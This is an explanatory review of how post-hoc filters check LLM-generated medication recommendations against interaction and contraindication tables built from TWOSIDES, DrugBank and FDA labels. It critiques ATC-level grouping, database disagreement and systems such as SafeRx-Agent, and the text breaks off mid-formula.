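# Checking LLM medication recommendations for drug interactions and contraindications after generation

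## Drug sets, interactions and contraindications: what is being checked

Medication recommendation is the task of predicting the set of drugs for a patient's current hospital visit from the patient's diagnoses, procedures and earlier visits. Researchers now often use large language models (LLMs) for this task. An LLM can recommend a drug that suits one diagnosis but endangers the patient, because the drug interacts with another on the list or is contraindicated by another of the patient's conditions. One safeguard is a post-hoc filter, a separate program that checks the list after the model has produced it and does not depend on the model. The filter looks up every pair of drugs, and every drug against every diagnosis, in tables built from pharmacological sources. The system then removes, replaces or flags the drugs that cause a problem.

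### From a record to a set of codes

*SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical formal version of the task. A patient's record is a sequence of visits, each with a set of diagnoses, a set of procedures and a set of drugs. The model receives the diagnoses and procedures for the current visit, along with all three sets from every earlier visit. It must return a set of drugs chosen from a fixed vocabulary, and a scoring program compares that set with the drugs the hospital's clinicians ordered. Papers usually call this recorded prescription the ground truth, although it reflects only one team's choices.

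Earlier recommenders were neural networks that took the codes as input, and researchers still build them. *IngMamba* (Fan, Li and Zhu, 2026) describes one that gives each drug group a probability and proposes every group that reaches 0.5. Language models can also take free text as input and give written reasons for their recommendations.

In many tests, the prompt contains little more information than the codes did. The prompt in *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) lists the patient's insurance, language, religion, marital status and ethnicity, then the names of past diagnoses, procedures and drugs, then the current diagnoses and procedures. It includes no laboratory results or clinical notes. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models much fuller records, with allergies, home medications, laboratory values and imaging reports, and asked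 them to pick the right drugs, doses and routes from a list of options. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set in 46.1% of the 1,547 questions. Some errors were oversights, where the answer ignored a fact stated in the record, and a lookup could in principle catch these.

Most of these systems are tested on two public datasets from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III holds the records of more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 and includes 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 stays in intensive care (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Individual studies use small subsets of these records. Wang and colleagues tested their system on 1,586 patients from MIMIC-IV, with an average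 of 9.17 recorded drug codes each, and on 901 from MIMIC-III, with an average of 5.36. The diagnosis codes in both datasets come from hospital billing, so a filter that compares drugs with diagnoses is using the diagnoses the hospital billed for.

The prescriptions name individual products, which researchers translate into codes from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification, maintained by the WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology in Oslo. The centre's *Structure and principles* illustrates the five levels of a code with metformin, a common diabetes drug: A for the alimentary tract and metabolism, A10 for drugs used in diabetes, A10B for blood-glucose-lowering drugs other than insulin, A10BA for the biguanides, and A10BA02 for metformin. Medication recommenders do not predict the fifth level. Most predict level 3 (ATC-L3), a broad group such as A10B, while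 Wang and colleagues predict level 4 (ATC-L4), a narrower chemical subgroup such as A10BA. By their count, the classification has 248 groups at level 3, 840 at level 4 and 5,495 substances at level 5.

Grouping keeps the vocabulary small, but one code can then cover drugs with different risks. Chen and colleagues give the example of heparin and enoxaparin, two drugs against blood clots that share the level-3 code B01A, and say that only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment. The two also share the level-4 code B01AB, the heparin group. The codes also leave out dose and route. Methotrexate, for example, is given as a low oral dose for rheumatoid arthritis and as a high intravenous dose for chemotherapy. Fan and colleagues add that interactions happen between active ingredients, and a single code may cover several.

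### Interactions and contraindications

A drug-drug interaction (DDI) is a change in the effect or risk of one drug because the patient is also taking another. *Drug Interactions* (Lynch, 2025), a chapter of the MSD Manual for clinicians, divides interactions by mechanism. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, one drug changes how the body's tissues respond to the other. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or excretes the other, so more or less of it reaches the place where it acts.

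Heparin and aspirin interact pharmacodynamically. Heparin slows clotting and aspirin stops platelets from clumping, so a patient who takes both bleeds more easily. Wang and colleagues use this pair to show what their filter detects, listing it as B01AB (the heparin group) and N02BA (the group that contains aspirin as a painkiller). Aspirin as a heart drug has a different code, B01AC06, so a table that covers only one of the two codes will miss aspirin's other use.

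Interactions vary widely in severity, and clinicians prescribe many interacting pairs on purpose. In rare cases, according to Lynch, the interaction is the aim. Doctors treating HIV, for example, give ritonavir with lopinavir because ritonavir alters lopinavir's metabolism and raises its concentration in the blood, which makes the treatment more effective. More often the patient needs both drugs and the prescriber accepts the interaction, as with heparin and aspirin after a heart attack. The prescriber then watches the patient, measures drug concentrations where that helps and adjusts the dose. Lynch advises replacing a drug when dose adjustment has failed.

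A contraindication is a condition of the patient that makes a drug unsafe or inadvisable. On drug labels, US regulations (eCFR) reserve the term for situations in which the drug's risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adds that the hazard must be known, not theoretical. Risks that don't meet this standard, including most serious interactions, go under warnings and precautions. For that section, the FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) discourages phrases like "use with caution" in favor of specific measures, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring.

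Even this stricter category needs interpretation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a contraindication between A02BB, a group of stomach-ulcer drugs, and O80, the diagnosis code for an uncomplicated delivery. The best-known drug in the group, misoprostol, makes the womb contract and can end a pregnancy, so under its US label, pregnant women should not take it to protect against ulcers. But obstetricians give it to start labour or stop bleeding after birth. A table with a single cell for the drug group and the diagnosis can't distinguish these uses. It also can't include an allergy unless someone has coded the allergy as a diagnosis.

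A system should therefore not aim for zero interactions. Wang and colleagues checked the recorded prescriptions against their yes-or-no interaction table. By the formula they give, about 30% of the drug pairs in the average MIMIC-IV prescription interact, and about 25% in MIMIC-III. A patient on nine drugs has 36 pairs, so 30% means roughly eleven interacting pairs. Some of these are counted only because the table marks two drug groups as interacting if any drug in one has a recorded interaction with any drug in the other. Others are part of ordinary hospital care, and a system that always returned interaction-free sets would withhold drugs that these patients' doctors wanted them to have. Contraindications are much rarer, and the same check found them in about 0.4% of the drug-diagnosis combinations in the recorded MIMIC-IV prescriptions.

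### One invented patient

In an invented example, a 71-year-old man comes into hospital with a heart attack (diagnosis code I21.4). He also has type 2 diabetes (E11) and severe chronic kidney disease (N18.4). His doctors order five drugs, and a language model working from his record proposes six.

| ATC-L4 code | Drug group, with a typical drug | Recorded | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B01AB | Heparin group (heparin) | yes | yes |
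| B01AC | Platelet inhibitors (low-dose aspirin) | yes | yes |
| C07AB | Selective beta blockers (metoprolol) | yes | yes |
| C10AA | Statins (atorvastatin) | yes | yes |
| A10BB | Sulfonylureas (glipizide) | yes | no |
| A10BA | Biguanides (metformin) | no | yes |
| A02BC | Proton pump inhibitors (pantoprazole) | no | yes |

Three standard measures compare the two lists, which have four drugs in common.

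- Precision is the share of proposed drugs that the doctors prescribed: 4/6, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of prescribed drugs that the model proposed: 4/5, or 0.80.
- Jaccard is the overlap of the two sets divided by their union: 4/7, or 0.57.

To score a whole dataset, Wang and colleagues calculate precision and recall on the pooled drugs from all visits, which gives more weight to patients with long drug lists. They calculate Jaccard for each visit and then average the results. Real scores are well below those in the invented case. OpenAI's previous-generation model GPT-5.2 reached a precision of 0.35, a recall of 0.44 and a Jaccard of 0.25 on MIMIC-IV with a plain prompt and no safety check.

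Suppose the interaction table lists one pair among the six proposed drugs, heparin with aspirin, and the contraindication table lists metformin as contraindicated in severe kidney disease. (A real interaction table would probably list more pairs.) The kidneys clear metformin, so when they fail the drug can accumulate and contribute to lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

The accuracy measures don't capture any of this. Heparin and aspirin count as two correct answers although they interact. Metformin and the proton pump inhibitor count equally as errors, but metformin could harm this patient. The proton pump inhibitor is a defensible choice that his doctors did not order, and it would protect his stomach while he takes two drugs that promote bleeding.

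Harmless mismatches are common in real data. Chen and colleagues give the example of metoprolol and carvedilol, either of which is acceptable for heart failure. The two share a code at level 3, so swapping them doesn't affect the score. They have different codes at level 4, so a model that proposes the one that wasn't prescribed loses both precision and recall. Wang and colleagues describe an 87-year-old woman for whom their system proposed twelve drugs, eleven of them among the fifteen on her recorded prescription. The twelfth was a laxative she had taken on her previous visit, which they regard as a reasonable continuation. The four drugs the system missed included a viral vaccine and an antifungal, and nothing in her coded record indicated either.

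Another weakness of the recorded prescription is that it merges everything doctors ordered during a hospital stay into one set. Chen and colleagues compared the orders doctors issued at different moments of the same MIMIC-IV stay and found almost no overlap (average Jaccard 0.054). That figure counts new orders, and a drug ordered on Monday may still be in use on Thursday, so it does not show how many drugs the patient was taking at once. It does mean that a lookup on the merged set may flag interactions between drugs the patient never took together.

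### From proposal to output

A system with a post-hoc filter works in four steps, shown here with the invented patient.

1. Generate: the language model produces a candidate set, in this case six codes.
2. Look up: a program finds every pair of candidates in the interaction matrix, a drug-by-drug table, and every candidate with every diagnosis in the contraindication matrix, a drug-by-diagnosis table. Six drugs make 15 pairs, and six drugs against three diagnoses make 18 combinations. These 33 lookups return two flags, a flag being one interaction or contraindication in the candidate set.
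3. Decide: a fixed rule, a further call to a language model or a person settles what to do about each flag. The options are to keep the drug, remove it, replace it or put a question to the prescriber.
4. Output: the system returns the resulting set, ideally with the reason for each change.

In SafeRx-Agent, the lookup takes less than a hundredth of a second and uses no language model. The decision takes one model call and about 1.8 seconds, out of roughly 30 seconds for the whole case, and the system skips it when the lookup finds nothing. The decision requires judgement because a flag by itself gives very little information. For the invented patient, the lookup marks two cells, one for a drug he should not have and one for a combination his doctors chose.

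## Building the interaction and contraindication tables

A post-hoc filter can flag only what its tables contain. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe most of the steps they took to build the tables for SafeRx-Agent. They took interactions from TWOSIDES, a database mined from reports of side effects, and contraindications from US drug labels, then converted both into grids of ATC-L4 codes. This process omits some real risks and assigns some drug groups risks that most of their members don't have.

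### TWOSIDES and DrugBank

TWOSIDES lists pairs of drugs with the side effects that patients seem to suffer more often when they take both. It draws on reports that doctors, patients and drug companies send to the FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System. A report lists the drugs a patient took and what went wrong, but it doesn't establish that the drugs caused the problem.

The database therefore scores each side effect by its proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often it appears in reports on the drug pair and in reports on one drug alone. If 40 of 1,000 reports on a pair (4%) mention bleeding, compared with 2% of reports on one drug alone, the ratio is 2. A high ratio can have causes other than an interaction. Many patients who take both metformin and insulin have long-standing diabetes, which damages the kidneys, so reports on this pair will mention kidney trouble whether or not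 the drugs interact.

*Data-driven prediction of drug effects and interactions* (Tatonetti, 2012) introduced TWOSIDES and a method to correct for confounding by the patient's history, other drugs and the reason for the prescription, which adverse event reports often leave out. The method matches reports on a drug pair with similar reports and compares the two groups. According to *Database of adverse events associated with drugs and drug combinations*, it filtered out about half of the artificial associations in a test. Critics of matching say that it discards useful data and can make bias worse.

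Some of the signals have held up in a separate analysis of medical records, in which Tatonetti confirmed 47 interactions between drug classes. One finding suggested that taking certain antidepressants (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors) with thiazide diuretics prolongs the QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to dangerous rhythms. But most entries haven't been checked this way, and *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* warns against reading them as causal.

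According to the Tatonetti Lab's *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases*, TWOSIDES contains 868,221 significant associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 adverse events, counting only effects that neither drug alone clearly explains. *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* describes a version with 63,473 pairs among 645 drugs, or about 31% of the 207,690 possible pairs.

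The entries also differ widely in strength. *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* used entries with a ratio of 5 or more as positive examples and entries with a ratio below 1 as negative ones. A ratio below 1 means that the side effect was reported less often with the pair. Wang and colleagues mention no minimum ratio, and a table that counts every entry as an interaction treats the two kinds alike.

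DrugBank is the other source that researchers commonly use. Its curators read published research and record interactions with a description of the effect, so an entry in DrugBank is better evidence of a real interaction than an entry in TWOSIDES. But an interaction appears in DrugBank only if someone has studied the pair, published the result and copied it into the database. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* used a processed version with 192,284 drug pairs, sorted into 86 types of effect.

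That last step can fail. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used a language-processing program to search 160,321 articles published between 1962 and 2023, and found 111 interactions tied to severe reactions. They then looked for the same reactions in the records of more than 3.4 million patients. Nine of the interactions they confirmed were missing from DrugBank, which lists more than 1.3 million. One was methadone with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which may dangerously slow breathing. Another was the cancer drug ibrutinib with the heart drug amiodarone, which may raise the risk of an irregular heartbeat. A filter that relied on DrugBank would have missed both pairs. The search covered only drugs that at least one of five liver enzymes processes, about 80% of all drugs, so there may be more gaps.

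### From drug pairs to drug groups

TWOSIDES lists individual drugs, but SafeRx-Agent recommends drug groups, so Wang and colleagues replace each drug's identifier with its ATC-L4 code. They then fill in a grid with a row and a column for every code in the vocabulary, which has 274 codes for MIMIC-IV and 185 for MIMIC-III. A cell is 1 if any drug pair from its two groups has an interaction record, and 0 otherwise. A second grid, used for weighted scores, holds the sum of the drug pairs' frequencies in each cell.

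Both grids are then made symmetric, so that heparin with aspirin has the same value as aspirin with heparin, and the diagonal, where a group is paired with itself, is left out. As a result, the grids can't flag interactions between drugs in the same group. For example, ibuprofen and naproxen share the code M01AE, and taking both raises the risk of stomach bleeding, but after conversion the two drugs become one code, which leaves no pair to look up.

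The weighted grid measures how often reports mention a pair, not how dangerous the pair is. Pairs that doctors prescribe to millions of patients gather many reports even if the harm is mild, while a rare and deadly pair gathers few. TWOSIDES also lists near-identical effects separately. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* gives the example of "abnormal blood pressure", "high blood pressure" and "increased blood pressure". Adding up frequencies may count one effect three times.

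### Why one interacting pair can condemn a whole group

Because one interacting pair is enough to flag two whole groups, the table gets stricter as the groups get broader. For example, the macrolide antibiotics clarithromycin and erythromycin block a liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin and atorvastatin, so the statin builds up and can damage muscle. Azithromycin, another macrolide, barely affects the enzyme, and rosuvastatin, another statin, hardly depends on it. If the source lists only the four pairs that clearly interact, a table grouped by statins and macrolides will still flag rosuvastatin with azithromycin.

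| Level | Lipid drugs in the group | Antibiotics in the group | Possible pairs | Interacting pairs | Cell in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single drugs | simvastatin | clarithromycin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single drugs | rosuvastatin | azithromycin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ATC-L4 | C10AA: simvastatin, atorvastatin, rosuvastatin | J01FA: clarithromycin, erythromycin, azithromycin | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| ATC-L3 | C10A: the same three and ezetimibe | J01F: the same three and clindamycin | 16 | 4 | 1 |

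(The real groups contain more drugs.) At level 4, a patient on rosuvastatin and azithromycin is flagged because simvastatin interacts with clarithromycin. At level 3, a patient on ezetimibe and clindamycin is flagged too, although ezetimibe lowers cholesterol in a different way and clindamycin isn't a macrolide. Twelve of the sixteen pairs have no record of their own, but the table marks them all.

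If each drug pair independently has a probability p of having a record, a cell covering n pairs is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, that probability is 37% for a cell covering 9 pairs and 56% for a cell covering 16. Real records aren't independent, since similar drugs tend to interact with the same partners, so the true inflation is smaller. But TWOSIDES has entries for far more than 5% of pairs.

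Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the recorded prescriptions by replacing every level-4 code with its level-3 parent and recalculating the share of interacting pairs.

| Recorded prescriptions | ATC-L4 | ATC-L3 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, interacting drug pairs | 24.60% | 59.12% |
| MIMIC-IV, interacting drug pairs | 30.13% | 63.98% |
| MIMIC-III, contraindicated drug-diagnosis combinations | 0.23% | 0.57% |
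| MIMIC-IV, contraindicated drug-diagnosis combinations | 0.43% | 1.06% |

The patients and their drugs are the same in both columns, so the coarser level-3 codes cause the whole increase. For a MIMIC-IV patient with nine drugs, the number of interacting pairs rises from about 11 at level 4 to 23 at level 3. Two level-4 codes sometimes merge into one at level 3, which changes the number of pairs slightly. A filter working at level 3 would flag most of what an ordinary hospital doctor prescribes.

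Wang and colleagues' measurement supports the claim that level 4 overestimates risk less than level 3 does, but not their conclusion that level 4 avoids overestimating it. Level 4 also gets the statin example wrong, and they did not repeat the calculation for single drugs. They don't report how many TWOSIDES pairs they translated into codes, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 30% is due to the drugs and how much to the translation.

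Builders can also shrink the table. Fan and colleagues, whose recommender IngMamba works at level 3, kept only the top 60 side effects, then drug pairs that appeared at least 15 times, and capped the list at the 1,000 most frequent pairs. With this table, IngMamba had a pairwise DDI rate of 9.48% on MIMIC-IV, and the older recommender they compared it with had 18.75%. Those rates describe predicted drug sets for a different selection of patients, so they aren't directly comparable with the 63.98% above. Still, a model's choices are unlikely to be several times safer than doctors' prescriptions, and the smaller table probably explains most of the difference.

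### Active ingredients as the unit

Interactions happen between active ingredients, so Fan and colleagues argue that a table should list ingredients, as commercial interaction databases do. A table of codes can overstate interactions, and it can also miss them because two codes that look unrelated may contain ingredients that interact.

The antibiotic trimethoprim raises potassium in the blood, which is dangerous for a patient who also takes spironolactone, a diuretic with the same effect. Doctors prescribe trimethoprim alone (J01EA) or combined with sulfamethoxazole (J01EE). A table of codes needs a correct entry for each, while a table of ingredients needs only one entry for trimethoprim. Aspirin also has two codes but needs only one ingredient entry.

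To build their ingredient table, Fan and colleagues look up each prescribed product in RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's naming system for drugs, and extract its ingredients. They then collect the TWOSIDES records for each pair of ingredients. IngMamba's recommendations had an ingredient-level interaction rate of 20.63%. Fan and colleagues caution against comparing this with the 9.48% rate for codes, since the ingredient table is much denser. They also didn't run the older recommender through the same check, so the figure can't show whether the method made recommendations safer at the ingredient level.

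A more basic difficulty is that IngMamba recommends level-3 groups, which don't specify the ingredient the patient will get. To check ingredients, the program has to unpack each group into drugs that the doctor may never have intended, and Fan and colleagues don't explain how they choose them. During training they also convert the ingredient table back into codes, using the same rule that flagged rosuvastatin, which marks two groups as interacting if any ingredient in one interacts with any ingredient in the other.

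Ingredients are a good unit for a system that proposes named drugs. A language model can write "rosuvastatin" as easily as the drug-group code C10AA. The benchmarks require the group codes, but a hospital filter could look up the actual products. It would still need the dose and route for drugs such as methotrexate, and TWOSIDES pairs don't include either.

### Contraindications from drug labels

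For contraindications, Wang and colleagues used openFDA, a public service that provides US drug label text as data files. They took the version last updated on March 4, 2026, and kept three fields from each record: the substance name, the contraindications text and the RxCUI, an identifier from RxNorm. They then deleted records in stages, and the counts the paper gives for each stage add up to a starting total of about 255,000.

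| Step | Records removed | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| All label records | | 255,261 |
| Remove records without an RxCUI | 193,958 | 61,303 |
| Remove records without contraindication text | 27,769 | 33,534 |
| Remove records with several RxCUIs | 11,152 | 22,382 |
| Keep one record for each RxCUI | 19,617 | 2,765 |
| Remove records that match no ATC-L4 code | 629 | 2,136 |

The 2,136 remaining products cover 400 ATC-L4 codes, a little under half of the 840 in the classification. The first step removed three quarters of the records because they had no identifier. Many of the deletions lose little information, because dozens of manufacturers may sell the same drug with nearly the same label, but the effect of others is harder to judge. Labels for over-the-counter drugs usually list contraindications under a heading like "Do not use", so a search of the contraindications field will miss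 them.

Wang and colleagues removed records with several RxCUIs to avoid ambiguous matches. But an RxCUI in these files identifies one combination of ingredient, strength and form, so a label that covers three strengths of a tablet can have three RxCUIs. This step may therefore have removed labels for ordinary drugs.

When several records shared an RxCUI, Wang and colleagues kept the one with the longest contraindication text. This rule is simple to program and keeps the most detail, but the longest text may not be the most accurate. For example, until the FDA revised its advice in 2016, US metformin labels contraindicated the drug in fairly modest kidney impairment and listed shock, heart attack and blood infection as possible causes of the impairment. The current text is shorter and limits the kidney contraindication to severe impairment. If one manufacturer's outdated label is still in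 the files, the rule will select it.

One drug can also match several codes. The 2,136 products had 4,434 matches, about two each, and a product's contraindications presumably go to every code it matches. Methotrexate has one code as a cancer drug (L01BA) and another as an immune suppressant (L04AX). Its US label rules out use in pregnancy for conditions other than cancer, so the two codes should have different entries.

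Wang and colleagues leave out the most important step, which is how they turned the label text into diagnoses. The finished table has a column for every diagnosis code, but their description stops at the 400 drug codes, and they don't say whether they checked the result. The metformin label defines severe kidney impairment by a measurement of how well the kidneys filter blood, while the diagnosis codes for chronic kidney disease run from N18.1 for stage 1 to N18.6 for end-stage disease. If the table includes the whole N18 family, the program will flag metformin for patients with mild disease who can safely take it. If it includes only the codes for stages 4 and above, the program will miss acute kidney failure (N17), which is common in intensive care. Matching words, asking a language model and employing a clinical coder would each produce a different table.

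This step may have produced the doubtful entry for misoprostol's group and uncomplicated delivery. Wang and colleagues describe the entries in the weighted version of the table as frequencies, but they don't explain what they counted in the label text.

*Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses South Korea's Drug Utilization Review instead of free-text labels. This official list has structured entries that a program can read directly. Entries for children include an age limit, and entries for pregnancy have a grade of 1 or 2. Grade 2 includes drugs that are contraindicated in principle, such as one that reduced the survival of offspring in animal studies. Bang and colleagues treated both grades alike. The parts of the list they used cover only age, pregnancy and drug combinations, so they would not catch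 a conflict between metformin and kidney disease.

For *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 interactions from medical websites to test language models in simulated consultations. A similar collection could supply the data for a filter, but it would include any errors on the websites.

### How far interaction databases agree

A builder who distrusts TWOSIDES could buy a professional database. Professional databases have expert editors and grade the severity of each interaction, but they disagree about which interactions exist. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) checked 130 outpatient prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates against Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Every prescription included a drug against blood clots, and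 the average patient took about nine drugs. The three databases together found 1,143 interacting pairs, of which 799 (69.9%) appeared in only one database and 107 (9.4%) in all three. On these prescriptions, a filter that accepted a flag from any of the three would flag more than ten times as many pairs as one that required all three to agree.

The databases often gave different severity ratings to the 107 shared pairs. Micromedex rated 65 of them as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. All three gave the same rating to only 39. Micromedex rated the combination of apixaban, which prevents clots, and the painkiller diclofenac as major, while Drugs.com rated it moderate and Lexicomp rated it minor. Micromedex advised against combining atorvastatin with dabigatran, while the other two advised no action.

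Shareef and colleagues summarised the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for the recommended action. They didn't compare the ratings with patient outcomes, so the study can't show which database was right. They also had to fit three sets of categories into one, which may explain some of the disagreement.

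Interaction databases grade severity on different scales. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, a Swiss comparison, had to match databases with four, five and six risk categories. *REFINE*, which describes an earlier recommender, proposes a model that distinguishes interactions by severity, in response to systems that treated them all as equally severe. To do the same, a builder has to choose whose grades to use. If the filter acts only on major interactions, switching from Lexicomp to Micromedex would almost quadruple the number of shared drug pairs it acts on.

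Overall agreement between interaction databases can be misleadingly high when neither lists an interaction for most drug pairs. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* (Suciu, Ardelean et al., 2024) compared Drugs.com with WebMD on 7,658 pairs of cardiovascular drugs from different subgroups. The two gave the same answer for 79.1% of pairs, but in most of those cases neither reported an interaction. At least one reported an interaction for 2,182 pairs, and they agreed on the severity of only 580 of these (27%). Agreement also varied by drug group, from worse than chance to perfect, so a filter's reliability may depend on which drugs a patient takes.

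Public databases have the same problem. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) compared DrugBank with NDF-RT, a US government drug terminology, and found an overlap of 24–30%. Each covered about 60% of a reference list of 360 critical interactions. Both databases have changed since then. More recently, *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a Danish study, combined 15 sources, including DrugBank and TWOSIDES, into a set of 2,558,568 different interactions and found little overlap between the sources. The Danish researchers suggest that the sources differ because they serve different purposes. Some cover only HIV, cancer or liver disease, and one focuses on drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm.

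### When a pair is not in the table

Some drugs are missing from interaction databases entirely, so a checker that relies on those databases can't flag them. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found that Drugs.com had no entry for 43 of the psychiatric drugs it examined, including tiapride, which doctors use in treating alcohol withdrawal. The versions of TWOSIDES that researchers commonly use stop at reports from 2014, so they can't cover drugs approved later.

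SafeRx-Agent counts any drug pair or drug-diagnosis combination missing from its tables as safe, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the reported rates are lower bounds on the true risk. The uncovered pairs still count in the denominator. If a patient takes nine drugs and the interaction table has no data on two of them, 15 of the 36 pairs involve at least one of those two, so the rate would be only 58% even if every other pair interacted. As a result, a patient on new or unusual drugs will tend to look safer than a patient on old ones.

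The reported interaction rate would be a lower bound if missing entries were the only error, but the any-pair rule and TWOSIDES signals that don't reflect a real interaction push it up. A reported rate of 30% leaves out some real interactions and includes some false ones, and nobody has measured which error is larger. For contraindications, missing entries may be the bigger concern, because the table covers fewer than half of the level-4 codes. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 274 codes in their MIMIC-IV vocabulary fall outside the 400 in the table.

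The convention also affects how researchers test language models. As the safe answer to each multiple-choice question, Zhao and colleagues picked a drug that treats the same condition and whose entry in their database doesn't include the risk in question. If the database is incomplete, the "safe" answer may be unsafe, and a model that correctly avoids it will lose a point.

A table could instead have three values: interaction, no known interaction and no data. Bang and colleagues do something similar. When a drug isn't on the Korean list for pregnancy, their reference answer explains that the list gives it no contraindication grade and that the decision depends on the patient's condition and the doctor's judgement. A filter could do the same for drugs its tables don't cover, so that a doctor could tell which drugs passed the check and which were never checked.

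## How a filter flags, removes or replaces drugs

Once the tables exist, finding the flags takes a few lines of code. Deciding what to do about them is harder, and the systems below, all from 2026, handle them differently.

### SafeRx-Agent: a fixed lookup and a model's decision

SafeRx-Agent's check starts after its language-model agents have merged their proposals into one candidate set. A lookup in an interaction table flags drugs and records whether the patient took each flagged drug on the previous admission. It also records the drug's interaction degree, which is the number of other drug groups it interacts with anywhere in the table. A language model then receives the flags and returns lists of drugs to keep and remove, with a short reason for each removal.

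The algorithm that Wang and colleagues print goes through the flags one by one, but their prompt puts all of them into a single call. A single call lets the model see that removing one drug would settle several flags. The system skips the call when there are no flags, yet it averaged 1.0 calls per case on MIMIC-IV, so nearly every candidate set must have contained at least one. The prompt gives the model these instructions:

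- Prefer to keep a drug that the patient took before this admission, unless the interaction is severe.
- In an interacting pair, prefer to remove the drug with the higher interaction degree and the lower clinical necessity.
- Remove a contraindicated drug, unless the patient took it before and the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
- Remove drugs only when there is a clear safety signal.

Prior use is useful evidence because a patient who has already taken a pair without trouble will probably tolerate it again. The model doesn't get the information it needs to follow the other instructions. The interaction table records only whether a pair interacts, so the model has to judge severity from its own knowledge. Interaction degree is a poor substitute for severity. Under the any-pair rule, a group's degree grows with its number of members and its history of reports, so it doesn't measure how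 dangerous a particular pair is.

Clinical necessity is even harder to judge. The paper's formal description gives the model the patient's record and a table of drug indications, but the printed prompt has only four parts: the proposed drugs, the drugs from the previous visit, the interacting pairs and the contraindicated combinations. A diagnosis appears only if a drug is contraindicated for it. The call averages 587 tokens (word fragments) of input, against 7,775 for the earlier step that reads the whole record, which suggests that the model doesn't see the full record here.

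For the invented patient from the first section, the lookup returns the interaction between heparin and aspirin, and the contraindication of metformin in severe kidney disease. If this is his first recorded admission, no drug is protected by prior use, so the instructions clearly require the model to remove metformin.

It is less certain what the model will do with heparin and aspirin. The prompt doesn't mention the patient's heart attack, although a capable model could guess it from the other drugs. If the model keeps both, the output is five drugs, four of which his doctors also ordered. Precision rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and recall stays at 0.80. If the model follows interaction degree, it may drop heparin, which has a higher degree than aspirin as a painkiller in Wang and colleagues' example (42 against 38). Recall then falls to 0.60, and the patient loses a standard treatment for heart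 attack.

Suppose he had taken metformin on a previous admission, as many people with type 2 diabetes would have. The prompt would then favor keeping it. But his kidneys may have been healthier during that admission, so the earlier prescription is weak evidence that the drug is safe today. Prior use is better evidence of safety when the concern is an interaction between two drugs than when it is a contraindication caused by a worsening disease.

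Either way, removing metformin leaves his diabetes untreated. His doctors ordered glipizide, a sulfonylurea, but the published algorithm can only delete drugs. The prompt may allow replacement, because its output format has an optional field for a drug from the same therapeutic subgroup, which could hold the sulfonylurea code. With the open model Qwen3-32B on MIMIC-IV, recall was 1.4 points higher with the filter than without it, but deleting drugs from a set can't raise recall. Some replacements may have reached the output, or the two figures may come from separate runs.

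The check costs little. Besides the 1.8 seconds for the model's decision, it adds about 2% to the text the system has to process.

This step doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, however, because the lookup finds the same flags every time but the model can keep any flagged drug. Wang and colleagues run the step at temperature 0, which makes the model's answers nearly repeatable but not necessarily correct. Strictness also varied by model. On MIMIC-IV, GPT-5.2 cut the average set from 8.7 drugs to 6.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut it only from 15.8 to 14.4. The comparison isn't exact because each model judged its own proposals, but both had the same tables and instructions. Some listed contraindications remained after the check with all four models.

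### SEMPA: debate first, rules last

*Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes SEMPA, a system in which one instance of a language model proposes a prescription and another instance of the same model criticises it. SEMPA applies fixed rules after the model has made its judgement.

1. Retrieve: a program ranks up to 300 drugs by relevance. Half of the relevance score measures how close the drug is to the patient's diagnoses in a graph of drugs, diseases and proteins. The other half measures how closely its molecule resembles the first-line drugs for those diagnoses.
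2. Propose: the proposer drafts a prescription from these candidates and gives its reasons.
3. Criticise: the critic scores the draft for coverage of the patient's conditions, safety, molecular mechanism and reasoning, and sends back its objections.
4. Repeat: the proposer revises the draft. The debate ends after five rounds, or earlier if the critic's score rises by less than 0.15.
5. Apply rules: a program removes drugs until the set satisfies an interaction limit and a contraindication rule.

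The interaction limit uses a severity-weighted score. For a set of K drugs, the score is

Ψ = (sum of the weights of all interacting pairs) ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

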